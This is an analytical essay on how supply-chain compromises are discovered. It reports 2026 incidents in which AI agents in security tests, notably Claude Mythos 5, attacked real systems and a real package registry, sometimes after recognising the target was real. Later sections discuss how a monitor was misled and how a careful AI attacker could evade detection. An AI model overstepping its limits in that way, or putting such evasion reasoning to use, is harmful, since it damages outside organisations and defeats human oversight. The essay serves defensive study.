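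The model's package was exposed for 18 minutes, close to the shortest exposures of ordinary thieves' packages in 2026, such as Tensorlake's 11 minutes. It was easy to catch because scanners look for new packages that copy every environment variable during installation and then run a program from the internet.

The imitation package also had almost no users to harm. Hakan found 19 downloads that day with pip, Python's standard installer, which is consistent with 15 machines if some fetched more than one version. The real MLflow had 778,243. He calculated that if one percent of those downloads had gone to the imitation, the model would have collected about 7,800 sets of credentials in a day. One percent is only a guess, but an attacker who hijacks an existing package doesn't have to rely on confusion over names. LiteLLM's malicious releases were downloaded tens of thousands of times before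 anyone noticed them.

The only known victims were therefore machines that scan for such packages. A scanner often has to run a program to see what it does, and one company's scanner ran this package where the package could read working credentials. Anthropic thinks that scanner treated anything from PyPI as safe to install.

The package was recognised as malicious within minutes, but the public took weeks to connect it with an AI model. Anthropic's July account gave neither the package's name nor its upload date, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) used the date of the announcement. On 6 September, a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents, who goes by Boyd, suggested that the package was mlflow-ui. He told Hakan that he had found it "with the help of A.I." The OSV entry has named Anthropic's agent as the author since 9 September.

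### Intrusions that stayed in the logs

Anthropic itself learned what its model had done on 24 July, six days after the upload, and only because of another company's announcement. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests on 23 July. It looked through 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents. The other two were direct break-ins, not supply-chain attacks:

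- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target whose name matched a real company's website. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of customer or business data. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real and continued.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised the company as real.

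Anthropic informed the three affected organisations on 27 July. Two replied that they had not noticed anything. The third had not replied when Anthropic published its account three days later, so it was not known whether it had noticed anything. Some press reports went further, including one in the Washington Post, which wrote that the systems had hacked into three companies "undetected", according to a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Anthropic is the only source for the claim that two organisations noticed nothing, and for the version in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its intruder itself.

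The first search also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, while gathering records for outside investigators, in a set of test runs that had been left out although they too had internet access. The first search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs because the company wanted to publish quickly.

The table shows how long each incident went unnoticed at Anthropic. The company dates the earliest of the first three to April. That must be the one involving Opus 4.7, because the research model's log shows a June date.

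| Model | Intrusion | Anthropic found it | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 85 to 114 days |
| Internal research model | Probably June 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 24 to 53 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 18 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 6 days |

The delays get shorter down the table only because one search uncovered three of the compromises on the same day. Without OpenAI's announcement, the delays would all have been longer.

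Anthropic had the evidence from the start, because its logs recorded the models' reasoning and every command they ran. At action 81, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be a supply-chain attack and not acceptable, but then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. It published the package more than 1,300 actions later. Anyone reading the log as the test ran would have had hours to stop it, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company generally reviewed only a sample of such logs, after the tests had finished.

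After finding the January case, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million logs. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and selected 9.2 million logs, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This result is useful but limited, because Anthropic designed the search after seeing those four cases. Like the look-back searches after SolarWinds, it is most informative about incidents that resemble the known ones.

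METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and records for an initial eight weeks. It had already examined the OpenAI case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns a hack lasting several days in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved agents working alone. METR published a long report on Anthropic in November, but it covers how far AI speeds up the company's research and is separate from the hacking inquiry, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The account of what happened inside Anthropic's tests therefore still comes from the company's own analysis. METR also did an initial check of its own tests and found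 no evidence of agents hacking outsiders (METR, 2026).

### Agents with their safeguards off

Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in any of the four incidents. Claude used a false author and imitated MLflow as part of its attack on the fictional company, and it explained both in a log that it had no reason to think was private. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have behaved differently at almost every step, so the 18 minutes are weak evidence of how long a careful AI system could keep a package on PyPI.

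The incidents are better evidence of what such an agent will do unasked. In July, Anthropic attributed them mainly to a faulty test setup, because the models had said they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, after showing the outputs that Claude Mythos 5 had received, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly said so for about 1% during the actual run.

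Anthropic then restarted the run from earlier points with altered evidence. Stronger signs of a real internet made the model more likely to write that the target might be real, but hardly changed how often it went ahead. When one line of the output stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped the model 90% of the time if it came just before the next action, and 40% if it came three steps earlier. The restarted runs only approximate the real one, because another model generates the responses, but they suggest that the false instruction about internet access was not the only cause of the model's behavior.

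The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's security testing, again without the usual safeguards. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration mistake can't explain its behaviour. Reuters, as summarised by Tanrıverdi, reported that a student in Texas had warned others about a malicious GitHub update that came from an Anthropic agent.

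Anthropic has used simulation to investigate one possible cause. It trained a model on 80 exercises in which earlier models had cheated, or could have cheated, to get a high score. In simulated security tests, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside organisations' systems. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The company concluded that substantial cheating in training can make a model willing to carry out long series of harmful actions. Another AI model generated all the responses the model received, so the tests don't show whether a real supplier or registry would have noticed the attacks.

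It is unclear how well simulated results carry over to real situations. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated. Anthropic has since begun to examine this behavior routinely. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries.

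### AI as a reader of logs

Large-scale detection already depends on AI to review material, because there is too much for people to read. At one minute per log, a person working full time would have needed about 77 years to get through the 9.2 million logs that Claude reviewed.

Such a reader can be misled in ways a person might not expect. Anthropic tested whether four safeguards, two of them new, would have caught the three incidents from its July account:

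| Safeguard | What it does | Incidents it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitor | Blocks an action before it runs and alerts a person | All three, reliably |
| Filters on the public model Claude Fable 5 | Block prohibited hacking | All three |
| Filters in Claude Code's automatic mode | Block dangerous actions that the assistant takes by itself | Two of three |
| Later review of the model's written reasoning | Looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness | All but the Mythos 5 package |

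The last tool missed the one supply-chain attack because it relied on the model's argument that the environment was simulated and so nobody was being harmed. Jia Tan's explanation of the Valgrind errors might have satisfied an engineer at the xz project in the same way. A monitor that checks actions instead of explanations, such as whether a program has just uploaded something to PyPI, is harder to mislead. The live monitor's good result is limited as evidence because Anthropic built the monitor after the incidents and knew what it had to find, whereas the two sets of filters were already part of the company's public products.

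An AI system's alarm helps only if the person who receives it takes it seriously. Anthropic also uses automated monitors to look for faults in the exercises on which it trains its models, and it found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which kept the faulty exercises in use longer. 3CX likewise dismissed SentinelOne's correct alarm as a false positive.

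### AI as a reader of code

A reviewer that could read every new release as closely as Freund read xz would catch compromises that scanners miss. The closest measurement of this ability used accidental errors. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of its models on 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it is expected to follow. The bugs came from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite and the compression tool zstd. They resemble a planted flaw in one respect, because the code doesn't look like malware and a reader has to work out what it was supposed to do.

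The model received the source code without the correction and tried to write an input that would trigger the bug. Anthropic counted a success if the faulty and the corrected versions responded differently to that input. It gave the model three attempts at each bug and tried four methods with Claude Mythos 5:

| Method | Found without a hint | Found when told the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews the code as an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
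| The model tries to argue that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing, which feeds the program masses of varied inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which works out what inputs lead where | 0 | 2 confirmed |

The difference between the columns matters for detecting backdoors. The model found nearly everything when it was told which rule the code broke, but about half when it had to infer the rule. Investigators had a similar advantage after FireEye told them in December 2020 what to search for, but whoever first discovers a compromise doesn't have that information.

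Newer models do better. In the harder version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement may come from memory, because the newer models could recall most of the bugs that had become public by the end of 2024 even without seeing the code. Nine of the 21 bugs were unknown to every model. Mythos 5.2 found five of those nine (56%) and ten of the other 12. The 56% is the better guide to performance on code that nobody has examined before, though it comes from a very small sample.

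The test does not show how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise. A model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run and succeeded if one worked. Checking them was easy because Anthropic could compare against the corrected version. Someone reviewing a new release has no corrected version and would have to judge each suspicion separately. PyPI receives about 2,500 packages a day, so a reviewer that wrongly flagged even one in 100 would raise 25 false alarms daily, compared with about two for the ordinary scanner in the 37-day trial.

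Anthropic's models have also found flaws that nobody had reported. In the benchmark runs alone, they found 316 further bugs, all in older versions of the projects, and 127 were new to the maintainers. In Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks whether other software is genuine, the agent found an error in the update process that could let the chip run unverified firmware, including a malicious update.

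This test would have missed two of the best-hidden backdoors. SUNBURST was not in SolarWinds' stored source code, so a model would have had to examine the finished Orion program to find it. Without the attackers' private key, a model could not have written an input that made the xz backdoor run a command, so it would have had to recognise the hidden code by reading it.

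## How much was luck, and what that implies for a careful AI attacker

The people who first exposed these compromises had no hint about where to look. Surprisingly often, a mistake by the attacker caught their attention. A more careful attacker, human or AI, might not have made it. How much that care would help depends on how many discoveries required a mistake, and on whether someone else would have found the same compromises without one.

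### Two older intrusions that broke something

Between 4 and 10 August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, intruders put their own software into three telephone exchanges at Vodafone Greece, then the country's largest mobile phone company. The software copied the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister, to phones the intruders controlled. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstruct the operation largely from testimony to the Greek parliament. Nobody has established who carried it out, or whether someone inside the company helped.

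Ericsson, a Swedish company, made the exchanges and included functions for legal wiretaps in their software. Phone companies normally run these functions through a management program that lists the authorised taps, so an auditor can compare the list with the taps that are running. Vodafone hadn't bought that program, so it had no list. The intruders also altered the commands that technicians used to inspect an exchange.

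The taps worked unnoticed for more than five months. On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software, and the update interfered with text messages arriving from another phone company. The exchange reported the failures automatically, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the cause. Ericsson's engineers searched the exchange's regular snapshots of its programs and data. They found the tapped numbers first, and then unfamiliar code equivalent to about 6,500 lines. Ericsson told Vodafone on 4 March, 39 days after the first failures and at least 206 days after the installation. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes an earlier account in which customers' complaints about text messages came first.

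A fault also exposed Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, detected it on 17 June 2010. Sergey Ulasen, who investigated it for the company, later told the story to his new employer, Eugene Kaspersky (2011), in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet*.

A customer in Iran had reported that computers kept crashing and restarting. Ulasen first suspected a faulty Windows setup or a conflict between two programs, but dropped those explanations when he learned that freshly installed computers on the same network were crashing too. VirusBlokAda's partner in Iran had already failed to solve the problem, both alone and with the company's technical support. The partner was also Ulasen's friend, so he messaged Ulasen directly. They started work by phone on a Saturday while Ulasen was at a wedding, and found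 the malware after getting remote access to an infected machine that Monday. Ulasen said he wondered how things would have turned out without that friendship.

Stuxnet's drivers had valid signatures, and the analysts concluded that they were made with a stolen certificate. Ulasen tried to warn Microsoft and the hardware maker Realtek privately, got no proper response, and published his findings.

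Another reason for the discovery, according to Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma*, is that the worm spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident. The two explanations are compatible, because the wider spread meant more people could notice the crashes.

In both intrusions, the attackers used a supplier's name as cover, and the victims at first had an innocent explanation. Neither was a supply-chain compromise in the strict sense, because the attackers didn't use the supplier to deliver their code.

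### What exposed each case

The table sorts 23 cases whose first clue is known. Its last column refers to the four steps to discovery: the abnormal event, the record, the pursuit and the link to the supplier.

| What exposed the compromise | Number | Cases | Where chance mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A side effect of the malicious code | 7 | Vodafone Greece, Stuxnet, NetSarang, event-stream, xz, chalk and debug, LiteLLM | The abnormal event, usually an attacker's mistake, and then the pursuit |
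| An attacker's later act at a victim | 1 | SolarWinds | The abnormal event, a new phone registered at a company able to trace the cause |
| A standing detector | 8 | CCleaner, ASUS, 3CX, eScan, AOMEI, Tensorlake, agent-framework, mlflow-ui | The pursuit, for CCleaner, 3CX and AOMEI. Little chance in the rest |
| An integrity check | 2 | Juniper, Codecov | The record, because somebody had to run the check |
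| A leak | 2 | Crypto AG, the NSA's intercepted shipments | The link to the attacker, which only inside papers could prove |
| Open use | 3 | M.E.Doc, the pagers in Lebanon, the Magento extensions | None on the defenders' side, because the attacker chose the day |

Two other cases fit none of these groups. Investigators found X_TRADER by working backwards from 3CX, and a researcher's public exploit exposed Webmin's backdoor.

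In six of the seven side-effect cases, the attackers made an avoidable mistake. The exception is NetSarang, whose backdoor made DNS lookups by design. The only luck in that case was that a customer's staff happened to question the lookups.

Standing detectors account for the largest group of discoveries. A complete count would make that group much larger, because scanners catch malicious packages in public registries every day and hardly any become famous. These discoveries also depend less on any one person. Two companies separately found the CCleaner backdoor, and three caught the malicious versions of agent-framework.

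But six of the compromises in the table lasted more than a year by at least one measure: Crypto AG, the NSA's interceptions, Juniper, SolarWinds, xz and the Magento extensions. Neither a scanner nor endpoint detection exposed any of them. In the SolarWinds case, FireEye did get an automatic alert, but it was about a login, not Orion.

Luck can also affect the timing of a discovery that would have happened anyway. Three organisations had traced trouble to an Orion server before FireEye did, and if FireEye had missed the backdoor, a fourth or fifth might have read the code and found it. Luck probably mattered more with xz, because the engineers who saw its memory errors accepted the maintainer's explanation.

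### Whether defenders see only the careless

The security writer Bruce Schneier argues that the luck involved in finding the xz backdoor is evidence that others exist. A few days after the discovery, he wrote on Schneier on Security that he thought such operations had already succeeded. In a longer essay, *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (2024), he wrote that it "seems impossible" that xz was unique. He also said that nobody can count how many maintainers attackers are pressuring, and wondered whether it was a dozen or a hundred.

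The strength of this argument depends on how lucky the discovery was. Suppose a backdoor like the one in xz had a 10% chance of being discovered. The chance of exactly one discovery would be 10% if there had been one such operation and about 39% if there had been ten, so the single discovery would be almost four times as likely with ten operations as with one. If each backdoor instead had a 50% chance of being discovered, the chance of exactly one discovery would be 50% with one operation and only about 1% with ten. Anyone who thinks the open-source community would soon have found the xz backdoor without Freund therefore has little reason to infer from its discovery that many similar backdoors remain hidden.

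A careful operation can also stay hidden for decades, as the sabotage tool fast16 did. *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (SentinelLABS, 2026) describes the tool, which was built in 2005 to introduce small errors into engineering and physics calculations. Somebody uploaded its main program to VirusTotal nearly a decade ago, and only one security product there flags it, with little confidence. The name "fast16" had also been public since 2017, in a leaked NSA list of other software the agency's hackers might meet on a target's machine, with the advice "Nothing to see here – carry on" beside it. The researchers connected the file with the list only after they had searched old malware for an unusual design feature.

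fast16 wasn't a supply-chain compromise, and it ran on versions of Windows with much weaker defences than today's. Nor does one such tool reveal how many others exist. It does demonstrate that people can have both halves of the evidence for years without putting them together.

Defenders also catch careful attackers who have bad luck, however. The xz attackers had prepared for more than two years. Omkhar Arasaratnam, the general manager of the Open Source Security Foundation, called the operation "incredibly sophisticated", according to Insurance Journal's *Why Near-Miss Cyberattack Put US Officials and Tech Industry on Edge* (2024). The people behind Vodafone's taps were experts in an obscure system. The survivorship arithmetic gives no way to tell how many other careful attackers had better luck.

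### The intruder's dilemma

Security specialists often describe a "defender's dilemma", in which the defender must protect every machine but the intruder has to get into only one. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) argued that the intruder faces a dilemma too, because once they are inside, the defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators of the intruder's presence" to start responding. Each machine the intruder enters adds many possible indicators, so large operations are the most likely to be noticed. Bejtlich acknowledged that this depends on how much the defenders can see, which security teams often don't control because other departments own the computers.

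Prevelakis and Spinellis make a similar point about Vodafone, writing that it is "almost impossible to hide secrets in somebody else's system". The attacker doesn't control the other software on a machine, the updates it receives or the habits of the people who use it. The xz attackers, for example, could not have known how Freund had set up his test computer, however skilled they were.

Bejtlich's argument applies less well to supply chains, because starting a response is only part of discovery. The US Trustee Program, Volexity and Palo Alto Networks each detected an indicator on an Orion server and responded, but none of them discovered the backdoor. Suppose an operation leaves 20 signs, and each has a 10% chance of being noticed. The chance that someone notices at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. But if only one noticed sign in ten leads back to the supplier, each sign has a 1% chance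 of exposing the compromise, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 18%.

A single clue is therefore much more useful when someone is able and willing to follow it to the end. Ericsson had such people investigating at Vodafone, and FireEye had them investigating its own network. But 3CX first told its customers to ask the antivirus company.

### What secrecy costs the attacker

Lennart Maschmeyer accepts that attackers can hide but argues that hiding limits what they can achieve. In his theory an operation has three qualities:

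- Speed is the time from the start of the operation until it has an effect.
- Intensity combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets.
- Control is the attacker's hold over the target systems and over the effects produced through them.

A gain in speed, intensity or control tends to cause losses in the other two. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target, so mistakes and discovery become more likely. An attacker who affects more machines gives more victims the chance to notice. Lowering the risk of discovery takes time. Maschmeyer adds that discovery usually ends an operation of this kind, because the victim can delete the malware and close the gap.

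He tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine. By his measure, the second attack on the power grid took 31 months, and its effects lasted at most 75 minutes. NotPetya took only six months and affected far more victims, but the damage spread beyond what he thinks was its purpose. He expects attackers to escape the trade-off only when they are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky. Stuxnet, which fits his description of a carefully controlled operation, took five years to develop.

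Several supply-chain cases follow the same pattern. The CCleaner attackers reached more than two million users and continued the attack on 40 computers. The xz attackers prepared slowly, but if Freund is right about their deadline, they then rushed the release, which left the backdoor too slow.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that Maschmeyer's low estimate of cyber operations ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, answered that these operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent. Even if Maschmeyer is right, an attacker without an urgent goal could accept working slowly. His theory also concerns operations that damage or manipulate something, and a spy who only reads files needs no visible effect. Crypto AG's owners kept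 reading other countries' messages for decades, at a scale few saboteurs could match.

### Checks that don't wait for a mistake

The fourth view is that defenders relied on luck because they hadn't used the evidence they already had. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that Vodafone and Ericsson could have found the taps long before the text messages failed. A statistical analysis of call records might have revealed that certain phones received a call whenever certain officials made or received one. The snapshots that engineers examined in February 2005 had existed all along, so regular audits could have found the same code. They add that Vodafone already analysed its records thoroughly, but only to study customers for its marketing department.

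Similar checks were possible in at least six supply-chain cases (Codecov, Webmin, event-stream, LiteLLM, xz and SolarWinds). In each, somebody could have compared what customers received with the supplier's own source or records. Side effects exposed event-stream, LiteLLM and xz, but a routine comparison could have exposed them without relying on a lucky observation. An attacker who writes better code can avoid side effects such as a slow login, but the altered file will still differ from the original.

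A comparison works only if the two things compared are independent. At Vodafone the intruders had changed the commands that technicians would have used to check the system, so Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer with its own software. Repeating a calculation on an uninfected computer would have exposed fast16's false result, but the tool spread through networks, so a second computer at the same site might well have given the same wrong answer. A comparison also can't help when the reference copy is bad. Crypto AG's machines worked as their real designers intended, and most of the xz backdoor was in the project's own repository, so a comparison against the repository would have found a match for that part.

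Discovery also depends on luck when nobody runs the available checks. Codecov had published checksums, yet two months passed before anyone reported a mismatch. Schneier blames economics for the lack of checking. He says companies save money by using free software and do little testing of their own, and that large technology firms never delivered the $30 million they pledged to open-source security after an earlier flaw. Systematic checks can make discovery much less dependent on luck than it has been, but mostly where somebody funds them and the attacker is outside the project.

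### What a careful AI attacker would change

The AI agents that attacked outside systems in 2026 did little to hide, so they are a poor guide to one that wanted to hide and was skilled at it. The list of discovery triggers is a better guide, because some triggers depend on the attacker's mistakes much more than others.

Side effects would probably become rarer. Several of the faults in the record, such as a runaway process or a warning message, are the kind that more testing before release tends to catch. Testing takes labour, and human attackers have a limited supply of it. In *C2*, a message to a security mailing list, Guido (2014) used this fact to argue against the defender's dilemma, saying that attackers can't invest equally in every opportunity and have to make trade-offs. AI labour could relax that limit but would not remove it, because no attacker can test on every customer's machine.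 For example, an old version of Node.js at one company exposed the malicious chalk and debug packages.

It is harder to predict how patient an AI attacker would be. An AI system doesn't get bored or need a salary during two years of helpful patches. But developers replace their models every few months, so a system acting for its own purposes might have less time than an intelligence agency, unless it could pass its access on to a successor. A system working for a government would work to the government's schedule. Adding labour can't shorten some delays. Jia Tan's reputation grew over two years partly because other people needed time to get used to the name, and running a thousand copies of a model wouldn't speed that up.

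No salesman or dismissed engineer would know about an operation run entirely by AI, so none could leak it, but the computers it ran on would hold records. Those records would help only if defenders could read them, and a criminal running a copy of the model on private machines would have no reason to share them. Even with full logs of its own models' break-ins, Anthropic took at least six months to discover the earliest one.

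Integrity checks depend least on the attacker's mistakes, so they should lose the least value against a careful attacker. Standing detectors lie somewhere in between. They did well against thieves, but such an attacker's behaviour would resemble the attacks they were built to recognise less closely.

### Fifty operations at once

An AI attacker could also run many operations in parallel, and numbers work against secrecy. Suppose each operation has a 2% chance of exposure and the operations are independent. The chance that a single one stays hidden is 98%, and the chance that all 50 do is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The chance that defenders expose at least one is therefore 64%. More care lowers the risk, but more operations raise it again:

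| Number of operations | At least one exposed, if each has a 2% chance | At least one exposed, if each has a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 200 | 98% | 63% |

If an attacker cuts its chance of exposure per operation to a quarter but runs four times as many operations, its chance of being discovered at least once stays about the same. But at an exposure rate of 2%, 49 of every 50 operations stay hidden on average. The first discovery is most valuable to defenders if it leads them to other operations.

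Shared code and look-back searches can provide that connection. Suppose that whenever defenders expose one operation, they have a 50% chance of tracing each of the others from it. A particular operation then stays hidden only if nobody exposes it directly (98%) and none of the other 49 leads defenders to it. Each of the other 49 has a 1% chance of being exposed and leading to it, so it stays hidden with probability 0.98 × 0.99^49, or about 60%.

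| Chance that one exposed operation leads to a given other one | Chance that a particular operation stays hidden | Operations still hidden, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 49 |
| 10% | 89% | 44 |
| 50% | 60% | 30 |
| 100% | 36% | 18 |

These figures ignore chains, in which one traced operation leads to a third, so they somewhat understate what investigators would find.

Some past attacks left much more evidence linking their victims than others. Similar code led Kaspersky from the ASUS backdoor to altered games from other companies, whereas BRICKSTORM's victims had no domain or malware sample in common. Human attackers reuse tools partly because new ones are expensive. Cheap AI labour would make it easier to build separate tools for each operation, which would make searches for shared code less effective. The operations might still resemble each other, since copies of one model could unintentionally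 solve the same problem in similar ways.

That similarity is also a reason to doubt the 64%, which assumes that the operations succeed or fail independently. If all 50 used the same method, and defenders either could or could not recognise it, they would all succeed or all fail. The chance of any exposure could then be as low as 2%, though a failure would expose all 50 at once.

Uncertainty about the 2% has a similar but milder effect. Suppose defenders' products are equally likely to be almost unable to recognise the attacker's methods, with a 0.1% chance of exposing each operation, or fairly good at it, with a 3.9% chance. The average is still 2%, but the chance of at least one exposure among 50 operations is about 5% in the first case and 86% in the second, for an average of 46% instead of 64%.

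Dependence between discoveries can also help defenders, because one can lead to others. FireEye's announcement raised the chance of exposure for every intruder on an Orion server, including the unconnected group behind SUPERNOVA. Exposing one AI operation might set off a similar search.

### Secrecy until the moment of use

An attacker doesn't need to hide forever. Bejtlich (2009), in *Incident Detection Paradigms*, wrote that intruders generally can't hide "perfectly, continuously, perpetually". He conceded that short stays and small thefts are harder to detect, but considered both good for defenders. That is reasonable for ordinary spying, since a brief visit usually yields less. But a backdoor meant for sabotage only has to stay hidden until the attacker uses it. For example, learning about the M.E.Doc backdoor on the day NotPetya destroyed their data did not help M.E.Doc's customers.

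How much care helps an attacker depends on how long they need to stay hidden. Suppose defenders take two months on average to find a type of compromise, with the same chance of finding it each day. An attacker who needs a week then has an 89% chance of staying hidden long enough, while one who needs a year has a 0.2% chance. If a careful attacker's compromises stay hidden for ten years on average, the chance of lasting a year rises to about 90%.

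Even that careful attacker would have trouble keeping many backdoors ready for the same day. If 50 independent backdoors each waited a year, about five would be discovered on average, and the chance that all 50 stayed hidden would be less than 1%. This would hardly affect a plan that needs only one or two working backdoors, but the success of a plan that needs most of them would depend on whether defenders could trace the others from the first few they found.

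An attacker can also act early if discovery seems near, as Israel reportedly did with the pagers in Lebanon. An attacker with 50 hidden backdoors could likewise use the other 49 once one is publicly reported, and defenders might then have only days to find them.
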